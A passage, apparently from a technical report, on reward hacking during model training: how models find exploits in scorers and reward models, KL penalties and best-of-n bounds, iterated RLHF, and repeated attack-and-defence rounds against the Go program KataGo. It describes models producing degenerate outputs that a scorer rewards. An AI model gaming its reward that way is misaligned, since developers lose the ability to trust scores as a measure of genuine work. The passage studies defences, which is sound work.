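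Small tests are a poor guide to such rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each query is to produce a bad output and uses those estimates to forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. A developer could use such forecasts before large-scale selection, but the forecasts would become outdated once training changed the model.

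### Making exploits expensive to find

A scorer with exploits can still be safe enough to use if the model never finds them. In the example above, suppose synthetic training removes every exploit except one that occurs once in a billion replies. A run with 240,000 replies would almost certainly not produce it by chance. This is the best argument for training on degenerate outputs, because empty, copied and truncated texts are simple enough for a model to produce by accident and are therefore the most important exploits to remove. A rule outside the scorer can catch every empty text.

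A model can still reach a rare exploit gradually if each step towards it raises the reward. The hotel review that exploited BLEURT took thousands of training steps to emerge. Judging the risk by how often the finished exploit appears at the start of training therefore underestimates it.

Limits on drift from the starting model make both routes harder. If the starting model produces an exploit with probability $p$, moving all probability to that exploit gives a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ nats. The usual penalty multiplies this by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $p$ at one in 10,000, the penalty is $0.02 \times 9.2 = 0.18$. At one in a billion, it is only 0.41. The penalty deters exploits that gain little reward, but it grows slowly as exploits get rarer. A much larger $\beta$ would block more exploits but also limit genuine improvement.

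Best-of-$n$ can diverge from the starting model by at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, according to a result cited in Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). That is 1.8 nats for 16 candidates and 8.2 for 10,000. But Wahi warns against judging vulnerability by divergence alone, because a small change can be harmful if an exploit is already common, and a large one can be harmless if the scorer is accurate on the outputs the model ends up producing.

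### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

Developers can also keep adding new exploits to the training data as models find them. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports three rounds in which people wrote examples to fool a language model and researchers added them to its training data. The models became more robust with each round. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks stopped working on their reward models after two rounds, although other methods of attack might still work.

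Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF, with a large reward model in place of human judges. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest model's responses, trained a new, smaller reward model, and optimised a language model against it. After one round, training beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats pushed the true score below zero. After four rounds, reward models trained on new data kept the true score positive even at such distances, which are far greater than best-of-10,000 sampling reaches.

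Keeping the preferences from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original version each time worked best. Models that continued from an earlier exploit often failed to recover. The gains faded after three rounds, and every variant still showed some exploitation after four. The language model had only 410 million parameters, so a stronger one might find more exploits.

The most thorough test of repeated defence comes from the board game Go. Researchers had found that KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, loses to an otherwise weak opponent that lures it into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from such positions. This gradually made KataGo immune to the original attacker, but the researchers could beat it again by training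 the attacker further.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested versions of KataGo with more of this training. An updated attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker learned an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones, and it beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Training this second attacker took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

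Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence themselves. The table shows how two attackers fared against the final defender.

| Attacker | Positions per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained through all nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

Repeated defence made attacks harder but did not prevent them. The defender beat every attacker from earlier rounds but often lost to these two. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power, but its progress stalled at 4,096 positions per move, where the original attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo 97% of the time.

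Both attackers still used rings, with differences in shape that a human player could easily handle. The program had apparently learned particular shapes instead of the general danger, much as BiDAF had learned the position of the distractor. This happened even though repeated rounds provide more varied examples than a fixed script.

Go is in some ways an easier case than text scoring, because there are few legal moves and nobody disputes who won. It is harder in that Tseng and colleagues trained their attackers specifically to win, whereas a translation model starts out producing good translations, and its developer can limit its drift and stop training early. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. A developer who trains a model against a scorer gets some attacks without a separate search, because any exploits appear among the model's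 own outputs. But someone still has to recognise them as bad, since the scorer rewarded them.
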